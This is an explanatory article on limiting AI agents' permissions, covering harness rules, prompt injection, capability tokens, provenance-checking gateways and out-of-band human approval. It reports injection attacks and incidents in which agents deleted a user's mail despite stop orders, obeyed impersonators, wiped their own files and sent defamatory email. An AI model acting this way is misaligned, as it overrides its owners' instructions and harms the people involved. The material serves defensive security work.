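# Raising an AI agent's permissions through authentication outside the model

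## Agents, harnesses and permissions that start small

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, sending email, running commands or moving money. Agents generally get their authority from whoever starts them, and often get all of that user's authority. One alternative is to start an agent with few permissions and add more only when a task needs them, after a check that the model can neither perform nor fake. The check might be a signed token from another server, a tap on a hardware key or a fingerprint scan on somebody's phone. Computer systems have long used similar arrangements for human users. They are harder to get right for agents, mostly because of how agents work.

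### The agent loop

A language model produces text, so when an agent "sends an email", ordinary software does the sending. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

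Suppose an accounts agent at a small company is allowed to read supplier invoices but not to pay anyone without approval. A supplier sends an invoice for 4,800 euros. The model reads it and emits a call to the payment tool with the supplier's account number and the amount. No money has moved yet, because the call is only a few lines of structured text, and a program has to decide what to do with it.

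*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the security decision should be made at this point, because the user's intent, the credentials and the policy all have to be considered together here. It describes a model that only proposes an action, while the surrounding system has to establish who is asking, decide whether to allow the action and keep a record.

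### Rules in the prompt and rules in the harness

The company could write "never pay without asking" into the prompt, where the model will read it along with everything else and usually comply. Or it could configure the harness to stop every payment call until someone approves it.

Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows. Users write rules that allow a kind of call, deny it, or require the user's approval first. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. Commands on a built-in read-only list, such as listing a directory, usually run without approval.

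In February 2026, a prompt rule failed with no attacker present. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real one, the agent began deleting mail in bulk and continued despite three messages telling it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt it. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the cause was compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The large inbox triggered compaction, and the shorter version omitted her instruction. A rule in the harness's settings would not have been in the text that compaction shortened.

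Harness rules have their own gaps. Anthropic warns that a rule against a shell command matches the command as the model usually writes it, so the same program invoked another way can get past the rule. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox (the operating-system limits on files and network) applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Some harnesses also still rely on a model's judgment, though that may well catch a lot. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic has made the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user.

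### Prompt injection

In Yue's case the rule disappeared. A more serious problem is when someone else supplies a competing rule. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. The accounts agent is exposed in the same way, because every invoice it reads goes into its prompt, and anyone can send the company an invoice.

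David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection at the root because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, since it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks it quite likely that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an old security term for a program that one party tricks into misusing authority given to it by another. The recommended response is to put more effort into safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

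How often the attacks work depends heavily on the model. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in the files, terminal output and other material that agents encountered during 40 realistic computing tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if it influenced what the agent did or decided. Across 19 models, the success rate ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, with a mean of 19.6%. On a subset where attacks succeeded unusually often, stronger warnings in the prompt cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%.

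Those 19 models do not include the strongest of late 2026, and newer models resist attacks better. In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, reported by The Decoder, no attacks on its browser agents succeeded across 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

This progress weakens any argument that rests on models being easy to fool, but there is still a case for an outside check on payments. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a guard which is right 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and that attackers can search for inputs that make it fail. For example, an attacker could send fifty invoices instead of one.

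*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a more direct test. Uchibeke's system, the Open Agent Passport, checks every tool call against a fixed policy before the call runs, and no model takes part in the decision. In a public contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers persuaded the model 74.6% of the time when the policy was permissive. Under a restrictive policy, a similar group of attackers made 879 attempts and none succeeded. Uchibeke works for the company behind the system, and the two groups were not matched. The design also partly guarantees the result, since the code refuses a forbidden transfer even if an attacker has persuaded the model. That is a good reason to use such code, but as Uchibeke acknowledges, it doesn't stop a harmful transfer that the policy permits.

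### Authority and how much of it to give

Authentication means proving who someone is, while authorization means deciding what they may do. Surapani and colleagues separate the two because they fail in different ways, as when a request carries a valid token but exceeds what the user delegated.

A model left to handle authentication can be fooled. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study. An outsider changed a chat display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent inferred from the name and tone that it was dealing with the owner, then deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access.

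Ambient authority is permission a program has because of the account it runs under, whatever its current task. If the accounts agent runs under the finance manager's login, it can pay anyone the manager can pay, even while it is only sorting receipts. The opposing principle, least privilege, is to give a program only the permissions its current task requires.

A developer can work out that set of permissions in advance for conventional software, but not for an agent, because nobody knows the agent's task until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that page and write in that comment box, and needs nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right set of permissions changes. But the agent's prompt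 now contains text that strangers wrote on the page, so a model that works out the new permissions from its prompt may be influenced by that text. Wiping the prompt is secure but throws away useful context. Christodorescu and colleagues regard the general problem as open. Capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that name both a resource and a permitted use of it, are one way to express such narrow permissions.

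An out-of-band message travels over a channel that the agent can neither read nor write, such as a request that a separate server sends straight to the approver's phone. A "reply yes to continue" question in the agent's own chat window is not out-of-band, because the agent writes the question and anyone with access to the chat can answer it.

### From request to expiry

Computer systems have long started users with limited permissions and raised them only when needed. On Unix systems, a user works from an ordinary account and types "sudo" before a command that needs administrator rights. The system typically asks for the user's password, runs that command with the higher rights and then returns the user to the ordinary account. Similarly, a bank customer who has logged in can see the balance but must give a second proof of identity to make a large transfer, a practice known as step-up authentication.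 For remote payments, European rules also require that the customer see the amount and the payee, and that the approval code stop working if either one changes. Kodathala and colleagues take this requirement as their model for agents.

With sudo, the person who types the command also types the password. When an agent needs more permissions, the model makes the request but a person supplies the proof, so the request has to reach that person, and the answer has to come back, without passing through the agent.

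For the 4,800-euro invoice, the cycle begins with a small set of permissions that let the agent read invoices and request a payment. A gateway, which is separate from the agent, holds the bank credentials and checks each tool call. The model never has access to the credentials.

The agent requests the payment by emitting a tool call. In the design that Kodathala and colleagues built, the gateway's policy can allow, deny or challenge a call. It would allow the agent to read another invoice, but it challenges the payment, which means a person must approve it. A carefully designed gateway also fails closed, so it refuses the call if it cannot reach its policy.

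The gateway then runs the check outside the model. It holds the payment and sends the agent only a reference number and a notice that approval is pending. The finance manager opens the gateway's own page on a phone, reads the recipient and amount, and approves with a passkey, a private signing key stored on the device. The gateway verifies the signature and records a short-lived grant for one payment of 4,800 euros to this supplier's account.

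The gateway then executes the payment with its own credentials. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, it runs the call it stored when it asked for approval and marks the approval as used, so a second attempt fails. The grant expires after the payment or when the time limit passes, and the agent can again only read invoices. A longer grant would save the manager some interruptions but leave the agent with more authority when it doesn't need it.

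Surapani and colleagues use the established name for this pattern, just-in-time provisioning. It takes up people's attention, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) notes from earlier research that people overwhelmed by permission prompts tend to grant too much. So in practice, the starting set of permissions has to cover routine work.

### The usual threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do and which parts of a system the defenders rely on. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Six stated no threat model. Most of the others treated the agent itself as the adversary, on the grounds that injected text or plain error could lead it to do almost anything, even if the agent itself is not malicious.

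Kodathala and colleagues adopt the strongest form of this assumption, in which the attacker picks every tool call and every word the agent writes to explain it. The attacker can also send a flood of requests, replay old messages or split one large payment into several small ones. The defenders trust the gateway's machine, including the policy and credentials stored on it, and the approver's device, including its signing key.

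Designs differ over whether to trust the harness. Uchibeke trusts it, because the policy check runs from a hook that the harness must call before it runs each tool. Kodathala and colleagues treat the harness, and the whole computer it runs on, as controlled by the attacker. The difference is probably small for an agent that can only read invoices, but it could matter a great deal for a coding agent, since an agent that can run commands on a machine may be able to change the harness there.

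Even in the stricter version, Kodathala and colleagues exclude information that leaks through permitted reading, any route to the bank that avoids the gateway, a compromised phone, and a person who knowingly approves a harmful action after seeing an accurate description of it. A convincing fake invoice is a separate problem. If the phone shows the true account and amount, and the finance manager believes the bill is genuine and approves it, every check passes and the company still loses 4,800 euros.

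## Capabilities as unforgeable permissions

The finance manager's approval created a permission for one payment, of one amount, to one account. Operating-system designers call a narrow permission like this a "capability". According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design for a computer that many programs would share.

In their design, the operating system keeps a numbered list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as read or write. A program uses a capability by giving its number. Only the operating system can change the list, so a program cannot forge a capability. A program can also start another computation and give it some of its own capabilities, with fewer rights if it chooses, but it cannot pass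 on a right that it lacks. Security engineers call this narrowing of rights "attenuation".

### The confused deputy

Most computers instead give each file an access-control list, which names the users who may read or change it. When a program asks to open the file, the system checks the list for the user whose account the program is running under. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about how a check on a program's own permissions went wrong at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

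Tymshare's customers used a shared compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

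Hardy goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

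Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from both the operators and the customer and had no way to keep the two apart. With capabilities, the operators give the compiler one capability for the statistics file, and the customer passes it another for the output file. The compiler writes its statistics through the operators' capability and its debugging output through the customer's. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot direct the debugging output there, even if they know the file's name.

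An agent that runs under the finance manager's login is in much the same position as the compiler, and the problem grows with each added tool. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, gives the example of an agent connected to files, a database, email and a command line. The model can call any of these tools at any time, so text in an email can lead it to run a command.

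Hardy's solution only partly works for agents. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that a program holding several capabilities still has to keep track of what each one is for. A compiler can do this reliably because a programmer wrote the line of code that uses each file. But a model with separate capabilities for paying suppliers A and B chooses between them after reading text that either supplier may have written. Capabilities limit which accounts the model can pay but do not ensure that it picks the right one.

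### Lists, references and keys

Miller and colleagues argued against a common belief that access-control lists and capabilities are two ways of storing the same information. The belief comes from picturing permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. An access-control list is one column of this table, and a list of capabilities is one row.

They object that the table does not show how permissions change or how programs refer to files. With access-control lists, a program names a file and the system looks for permission, so one party can supply the name and another the authority, as happened at Tymshare. Access-control lists also assign permissions to user accounts in practice, while capability systems assign them to each running instance of a program. For the accounts agent, a run that only sorts receipts can therefore hold less authority than a run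 that pays bills, even if the same person started both.

Contrary to another common belief, access given through a capability can be revoked. Miller and colleagues accept that nobody can revoke the capability itself after giving it away, but the giver can hand over a forwarder instead. For example, a gateway could give the agent a reference to a small program that passes payment requests on to the bank. If the gateway later disables that program, the reference no longer works for the agent or for anyone the agent shared it with.

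Miller and colleagues distinguish capabilities that are references inside a system from those that work like keys. A program can pass a reference only to a program it can already reach. A signed certificate works like a key, since its holder can give a copy to anybody. Tokens sent between computers are strings of characters, so they are closer to keys. This is especially risky with a language model, because everything it reads and writes is text. If a token appears in the prompt, an injected instruction could lead the model to copy it into an email. It is safer for the harness or gateway to hold the token outside the prompt.

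### Macaroons

A token can still support attenuation. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes one that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short string. Anyone with the key can recompute the string. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right string or work back from the string to the key.

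Suppose the gateway that controls the company's payments has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with a random identifier, id, and computes the first signature:

`s0 = HMAC(K, id)`

With no caveats, this token would permit any payment the gateway can make. To narrow it to the supplier's invoice, the gateway adds three caveats, and each time it uses the previous signature as the key for the next one:

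`s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee = supplier's account")`

`s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount ≤ 4,800 euros")`

`s3 = HMAC(s2, "time ≤ 15:10")`

The gateway then issues the identifier, the three caveats and s3, and keeps the earlier signatures secret. When the token comes back with a payment request, the gateway recomputes the whole chain from K and compares the result with s3. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

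Suppose an attacker has taken over the agent and wants to remove the expiry time. The shortened token would need s2 as its signature. The agent has only s3, which was computed with s2 as the key, and HMAC does not reveal its key. The agent also can't change the limit from 4,800 to 48,000 euros, because it would need s1 to sign the altered caveat. It can add the caveat "amount ≤ 48,000 euros", but the gateway requires all caveats to hold, so the lower limit still applies.

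A program that received the token before the gateway added the expiry time still has s2 and can keep using the version without an expiry time. The three caveats also do not prevent the agent from presenting the token twice before 15:10, so the gateway must itself record whether it has already made the payment.

Birgisson and colleagues regard another kind of caveat as their main innovation. It requires fresh proof from a third party, for instance that a user has logged in to another service or that an abuse-detection service has approved the request. A payment token could be useless until a separate approval server supplies its proof. The same mechanism allows revocation, because a caveat can require a recent statement from a service that tracks cancelled tokens. Issuing macaroons also takes so little computation that they can expire within seconds.

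Only the target service can verify a macaroon, a drawback that Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge. Verification requires K, and anyone who has K can also issue tokens. Biscuit, a later token format, replaces the shared key with public-key signatures, which a service can check without being able to create them. The company's bank or its auditor could then verify a payment token without holding any secret.

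Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes a first design that combined all the signatures on a token into one. A holder could add a signed message but could not remove one without invalidating the signature. Eclipse Foundation's *biscuit-auth 6.0.0* uses a chain of signatures instead, and a holder can still narrow the token's permissions offline. Biscuit also provides a logic language for writing conditions, based on the database query language Datalog, which can express roles and delegation as well as simple limits. A macaroon's caveat is basically a string of bytes, and each developer has to invent a way to write and test it.

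### Tools offered without limits on their arguments

Both formats can carry a limit on the payee or the amount, but the limit has no effect unless some program compares it with the actual call. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined whether widely used agent software makes this comparison by default. The June 2026 audit covered two general frameworks for building agents, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, as well as the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code and looked for a check on the argument values between the model's tool call and its execution.

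None of them had such a check by default. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually confirms that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer choose which actions to offer and restrict the agent's key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. In effect, a model that was offered a tool had permission to call it with any well-formed values.

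Mellafe Zuvic calls the selection of tools "capability gating", but this use of "capability" is almost the opposite of Hardy's. Hardy's capability identifies one particular file, whereas a payment tool available to an agent does not identify any payee.

The finding concerns defaults. Developers can add their own checks to all of these products, including human approval, and the audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may have further controls. The defaults still matter if developers assume that the framework already makes these checks. To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain executed it against a mock payment system. A companion demonstration reproduced the result in LlamaIndex.

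Mellafe Zuvic then put a gate called ScopeGate in front of the same LangChain tool, and the gate refused the call because the account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate refuses calls to any tool the policy does not mention. It compares restricted arguments, such as the payee, with a list of approved values, and checks that an amount is a real number below a ceiling. For some actions it also requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. If an error occurs at any point, ScopeGate refuses the call.

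The reported tests are small:

| ScopeGate test | Unauthorized calls attempted | Unauthorized calls allowed | Harmless calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written attempts to bypass the gate | 48 | 0 | not applicable |
| 40 rounds against an AI attacker that saw the reasons for refusal | 29 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Payment agent running Latam-GPT | 10 | 0 | not applicable |
| Ordinary requests from two models | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

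Nine of the 40 rounds against the AI attacker produced only malformed output. The result for harmless calls is the weakest, because a gate that wrongly refused one harmless call in five would still let ten in a row through about 11% of the time. The bypass tests did find a bug in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because its comparison with the ceiling failed to catch it.

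The missing check matters more with some models than with others. In separate tests on 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic disguised the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The twelve cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the fifteen flagship models. The tests ran in a sandbox with no real payments, but the results suggest that a company should rely more heavily on the gate if it moves its accounts agent to a cheaper model.

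ScopeGate's approved values must come from people or systems that no model can influence, because an attacker who could add an account to the list would not need to bypass the gate. A fixed list suits a company that pays the same forty suppliers every month, but it is less useful for deciding whether the finance manager asked to pay a particular supplier today.

### Tracking where arguments came from

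A system can answer that only if it knows how the supplier's account number got into the tool call. Surapani and colleagues separate the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where each piece of content came from, and argue that the system should check both before it runs a tool. A macaroon supplies only the record of authority. It shows that the gateway permitted the payment, but not whether the payee came from the manager or a stranger's invoice.

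CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, addresses this with labels on data, also called capabilities. As *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) summarises it, CaMeL derives the steps of a task and the flow of data between them from the user's trusted request, then runs the resulting program. If the manager asks the agent to read an invoice and file a summary, the invoice can affect the content of the summary but cannot add a payment to the program. The labels record where values came from, so a policy can prevent the agent from using an account number from an invoice as a payee. These labels travel with data and restrict its use, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which belong to a program and let it reach a resource.

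*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, November 2026) combines the two ideas in a system for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token for that action. A gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool. The token names one agent and one session, so another agent cannot simply copy and use it. An agent that delegates work can pass on no more authority than it has.

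In the sample banking policy, a payment token expires after 30 seconds and can be used only once. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance. The model also has to declare a purpose from a permitted list, although Suresh and Gao do not treat its answer as evidence of good intent. The policy marks the recipient as an argument whose source matters.

The operator decides in advance which sources to trust. These usually include the user's instruction and some fields that the application controls, but exclude free text in emails and documents. AgentCap records the values that each source supplied during the session. If the recipient's account number appears only in untrusted content, the policy engine refuses to issue the token.

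Under this rule, the accounts agent could pay the supplier if the account number appeared in the manager's request or in a trusted supplier register. If the number appeared only in the invoice, AgentCap would refuse the payment even if the invoice was genuine. The sample policy does not apply the rule to the amount, so an altered invoice might still lead the agent to overpay the right supplier. To prevent this, the company would have to add the amount to the policy's list of protected arguments.

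AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which may block honest ones. The score starts at 0.8, falls by 30% after each refusal and rises by 1% of the remaining distance to 1 after each normal outcome. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment. At these rates, a single mistaken refusal would block further payments until the agent had completed about 79 normal actions, and each refused retry would lower the score again. Suresh and Gao report that no legitimate request failed in 23 variations of the settings, but each trial included only one such request.

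Suresh and Gao tested the whole system on two public collections of simulated tasks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 versions that contain an attack. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases with an attack, and they added 51 without one. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Loss of ordinary tasks completed |
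|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These are large reductions, but each figure comes from a single run, and neither model is among the strongest of late 2026. The attacks came with the benchmarks, so they do not show how well AgentCap would resist an attacker who had studied its policy. Some of GPT-4o's remaining failures came from arguments that the policy did not protect, or from untrusted fields that nobody had labelled. In others, the attacker wanted only a misleading text reply, which a gate on tools does not check.

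The checks take less than a fifth of a millisecond. The larger drawbacks are that the agent no longer completes some ordinary tasks and that someone has to write the policy. Suresh and Gao fixed their policies before the tests and did not adjust them to the attacks, but they used the benchmark's task descriptions to write the AgentDojo policies. A company does not know in advance everything its employees will ask for, so the agent could well fail at more ordinary tasks in real use.

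Having a model write the policy for each task might reduce that work. Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, which generates policies this way. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 68.04% of the ordinary tasks and AgentCap completed 78.35%. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

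An action can be wrong even when every argument in the call has an acceptable source. The accounts agent might pay the right supplier the right amount, then read a message saying the payment had failed and pay again. Santos-Grueiro's Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) system, published in July 2026, requires separate authority for the values in a call, for its effect and for the decision to make it.

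Santos-Grueiro's main example is a coding agent that reads the log of a failed test. The log's contents may determine which file the agent repairs, but they should not be able to determine whether it uses a database administration tool, marks a change as approved or triggers a second attempt. In CXI, trusted code can check a file path from the log and release it for use only in the file-path field. The agent may quote the rest of the log in a comment, but if another agent later reads the comment, CXI treats the quotation as untrusted again.

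The effect of a code change or a database command depends on its content, so checking fields is not enough. For a code change, CXI works out which files would change and their versions before and after, and a validator must authorise that exact result. CXI also requires a single-use capability for the event. A ledger marks the capability as used before the action runs, which prevents an unauthorised repeat. All three forms of authority refer to the same record of the action, so changing the action after the check invalidates them.

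A test on 20 constructed attacks shows why CXI needs all of these parts. A simplified version that tracked only the sources of arguments stopped 12. Another version had capabilities for individual fields but no ledger, and stopped 10. The full system stopped all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions. Santos-Grueiro designed the cases to exercise these distinctions, so the results do not measure how often each kind of attack occurs.

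In a larger test, a coding agent attempted 400 repository tasks under CXI. No unauthorised value, effect or call got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely, or 58%. CXI could not parse the model's output in 73 of the other tasks, the proposed change never received authorisation in 61, and the agent carried out an authorised change that did not complete the task in 35. Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 AgentDojo episodes, of which 199 ended with the task safely completed. The episodes cover six test conditions, so 199 out of 720 is not a completion rate for CXI alone. In the conditions that used the full check, CXI allowed 204 actions, and Santos-Grueiro found no unauthorised actions among those.

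How long CXI takes depends on whether the operator can control the model's internals. With open-weight models, CXI can stop untrusted text from directly influencing a protected field during generation, and preparing this restriction takes about 0.16 milliseconds per case. With a hosted model, the operator has to read the untrusted text in one request and fill in the protected fields in another. On AgentDojo, these cases took between 9 and 15 seconds. The hosted version also provides weaker evidence, because the operator can control what the model receives but cannot see how the model uses it.

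Someone also has to classify every field of every action. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, of which 85 needed protection, and came with 141 tests for the validators. A first review found 18 mistakes, nine of them serious. For example, some content had effects but wasn't marked as having them, and some approvals relied on ordinary language. Santos-Grueiro corrected the mistakes, but a company writing its first policy would probably make at least as many.

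## Proving a person's approval outside the model

Asking a person to approve a risky action is already common. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. The easiest place to ask is the chat where the person already talks to the agent, but that chat is not out-of-band, so a "yes" there doesn't show who typed it.

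### Claimed identity in *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software that deleted Yue's mail, and had email, a command line and accounts on the chat service Discord. Each agent had one owner, named in its instructions, but the model had no way to verify who was typing.

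The agent in the first section that deleted its own files for an impostor comes from this study. The agent, Ash, had refused a researcher's requests for sensitive information and referred them to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" in the same channel. Ash noticed, because a Discord account keeps the same ID when its display name changes, and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicions and accepted the researcher as Chris. A researcher later used the same method to report a fake emergency, and Ash emailed defamatory claims about a named person to its whole contact list.

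Asking for approval twice doesn't help if the wrong person answers both times. In another case, a researcher who did not own Ash wanted it to delete an email. Ash had no tool for this and eventually offered to reset its entire email account. The researcher approved, then approved again when Ash double-checked. Ash then wiped its email setup without consulting Chris, who later found the original message still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

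Two other agents, Doug and Mira, reached the right answer on weak evidence. A researcher emailed them posing as their owner, Andy, and claimed that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents recognised this as manipulation and refused to cooperate. They then asked for confirmation on Discord and treated the reply from Andy's account as proof, but an attacker who had taken over the account would have sent the same reply. The agents also rejected the researcher's offers of a photograph and of answers to personal questions. That was reasonable, but it would have left an owner who was locked out with no way to regain control.

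Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities and did not measure how often such attacks succeed. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one found the private-channel method. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so a current model might well be more suspicious, but it would still have nothing reliable to check. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent Discord ID to the agent's instructions. This would stop the name change from working in a new channel, but would not help if someone stole the account, and some other services have no such ID.

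### The independence test

Kodathala and colleagues offer a more general test. In their threat model, an attacker controls everything the agent can reach, including the chat and the computer it runs on. A proof of approval is independent of the agent only if this attacker cannot read it, produce it or answer the request for it.

A "yes" in the chat doesn't prove that the manager approved, because the attacker can send it too. If the manager types a six-digit code into the chat, the attacker can read it and use it first. An authenticator app computes such codes from a stored secret, so the attacker can produce them without the manager if that secret is on the agent's computer.

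The reasoning comes from ordinary two-factor login. A password and a one-time code normally count as two factors, but if a person types both into the same phishing page, the attacker gets them together and they amount to one factor. Similarly, a passkey on the manager's phone is independent of the agent, but one on the agent's own computer may not be.

Using a separate device, such as a phone, takes time and attention. Kodathala and colleagues found that it had no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's computer, though their approvers were simulated people and language models. The on-screen confirmation works only if the agent has not taken over the computer, so a separate device may add little unless the agent can run commands on that computer.

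The manager's proof has to pass the test and also apply to one exact payment. For instance, the passkey can sign a digest of the payment, which is a short value computed from the payment's contents.

### CIBA

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard way for a program to ask for a person's approval on a separate device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an extension of OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in to websites and apps. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth, which lets a program get limited access to someone's account without learning their password. An authorization server checks who the person is and gives the program an access token, which the program presents to the service it wants to use.

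In an ordinary login, the program sends the person's browser to the authorization server and back. CIBA skips this redirect, so the person does not have to be at the computer where the request started. Fernandez and colleagues designed it for requests made by people, such as a bank teller who needs a customer to confirm their identity. It also suits an agent that needs approval from a finance manager who is in a meeting.

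For the supplier's invoice, it could work as follows:

1. The gateway sends a request to the authorization server. It proves its own identity, states which permission it wants and identifies the manager, perhaps by email address.
2. The server checks the request and immediately returns a random request ID with an expiry time. In one of Fernandez and colleagues' examples, the ID lasts 120 seconds.
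3. The server contacts the manager's phone, authenticates the manager there and asks for a decision.
4. If the manager approves, the gateway exchanges the request ID for an access token, and the ID stops working. If the manager refuses or the time runs out, the gateway gets no token.

The gateway chooses in advance how it will learn the result. It can poll the server, by default at most once every five seconds, or register an address where the server sends either a notice that the result is ready or the token itself. To collect the token, the gateway has to prove its identity again, and the server checks that it issued the request ID to that gateway. An agent that saw the ID could not collect the token without the gateway's credentials.

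A CIBA request can include a short "binding message", such as a random code, to be shown on both the phone and the device where the request began. If the codes match, the manager knows that the prompt on the phone belongs to that request, which helps when several arrive at once. But the program making the request chooses the message, so if an attacker controlled that program, a matching code would not show that the payment was legitimate.

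CIBA also lets the server require a "user code", a secret that the person must supply before the server sends anything to their phone. This prevents a stranger who knows the manager's email address from triggering prompts. The code works poorly for agents, because a manager who typed it into the agent's chat would reveal it to the agent. Fernandez and colleagues forbid programs from storing the code, but a compromised agent could ignore that rule. The gateway or authorization server would have to limit the number of prompts in some other way.

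CIBA also doesn't specify how the manager proves who they are. The gateway can specify preferred kinds of authentication, but the authorization server determines which kind is used. One company's server might require a passkey, while another's might accept a tap on a notification.

### WebAuthn and passkeys

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published *Web Authentication*, the third and newest version of WebAuthn, as a finished standard in August 2026. WebAuthn is the standard behind passkeys. The device or software that holds a passkey is called an "authenticator". It may be part of a phone or laptop, or a separate hardware key that connects by USB, Bluetooth or a short-range radio link.

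The manager first registers with the gateway. The authenticator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the gateway, which stores it with the manager's account. The gateway must confirm during registration that the key belongs to the manager, because an attacker who registered their own key could approve payments later.

To approve the supplier's payment:

1. The gateway creates a challenge, which is a fresh random value. W3C's sample code uses 32 bytes.
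2. The gateway's page passes the challenge to the browser on the manager's phone, and the browser records the address of the page that asked.
3. The authenticator asks the manager for a fingerprint, a PIN or some other gesture.
4. The authenticator signs a message that covers the challenge, the page's address and some data about the authenticator itself.
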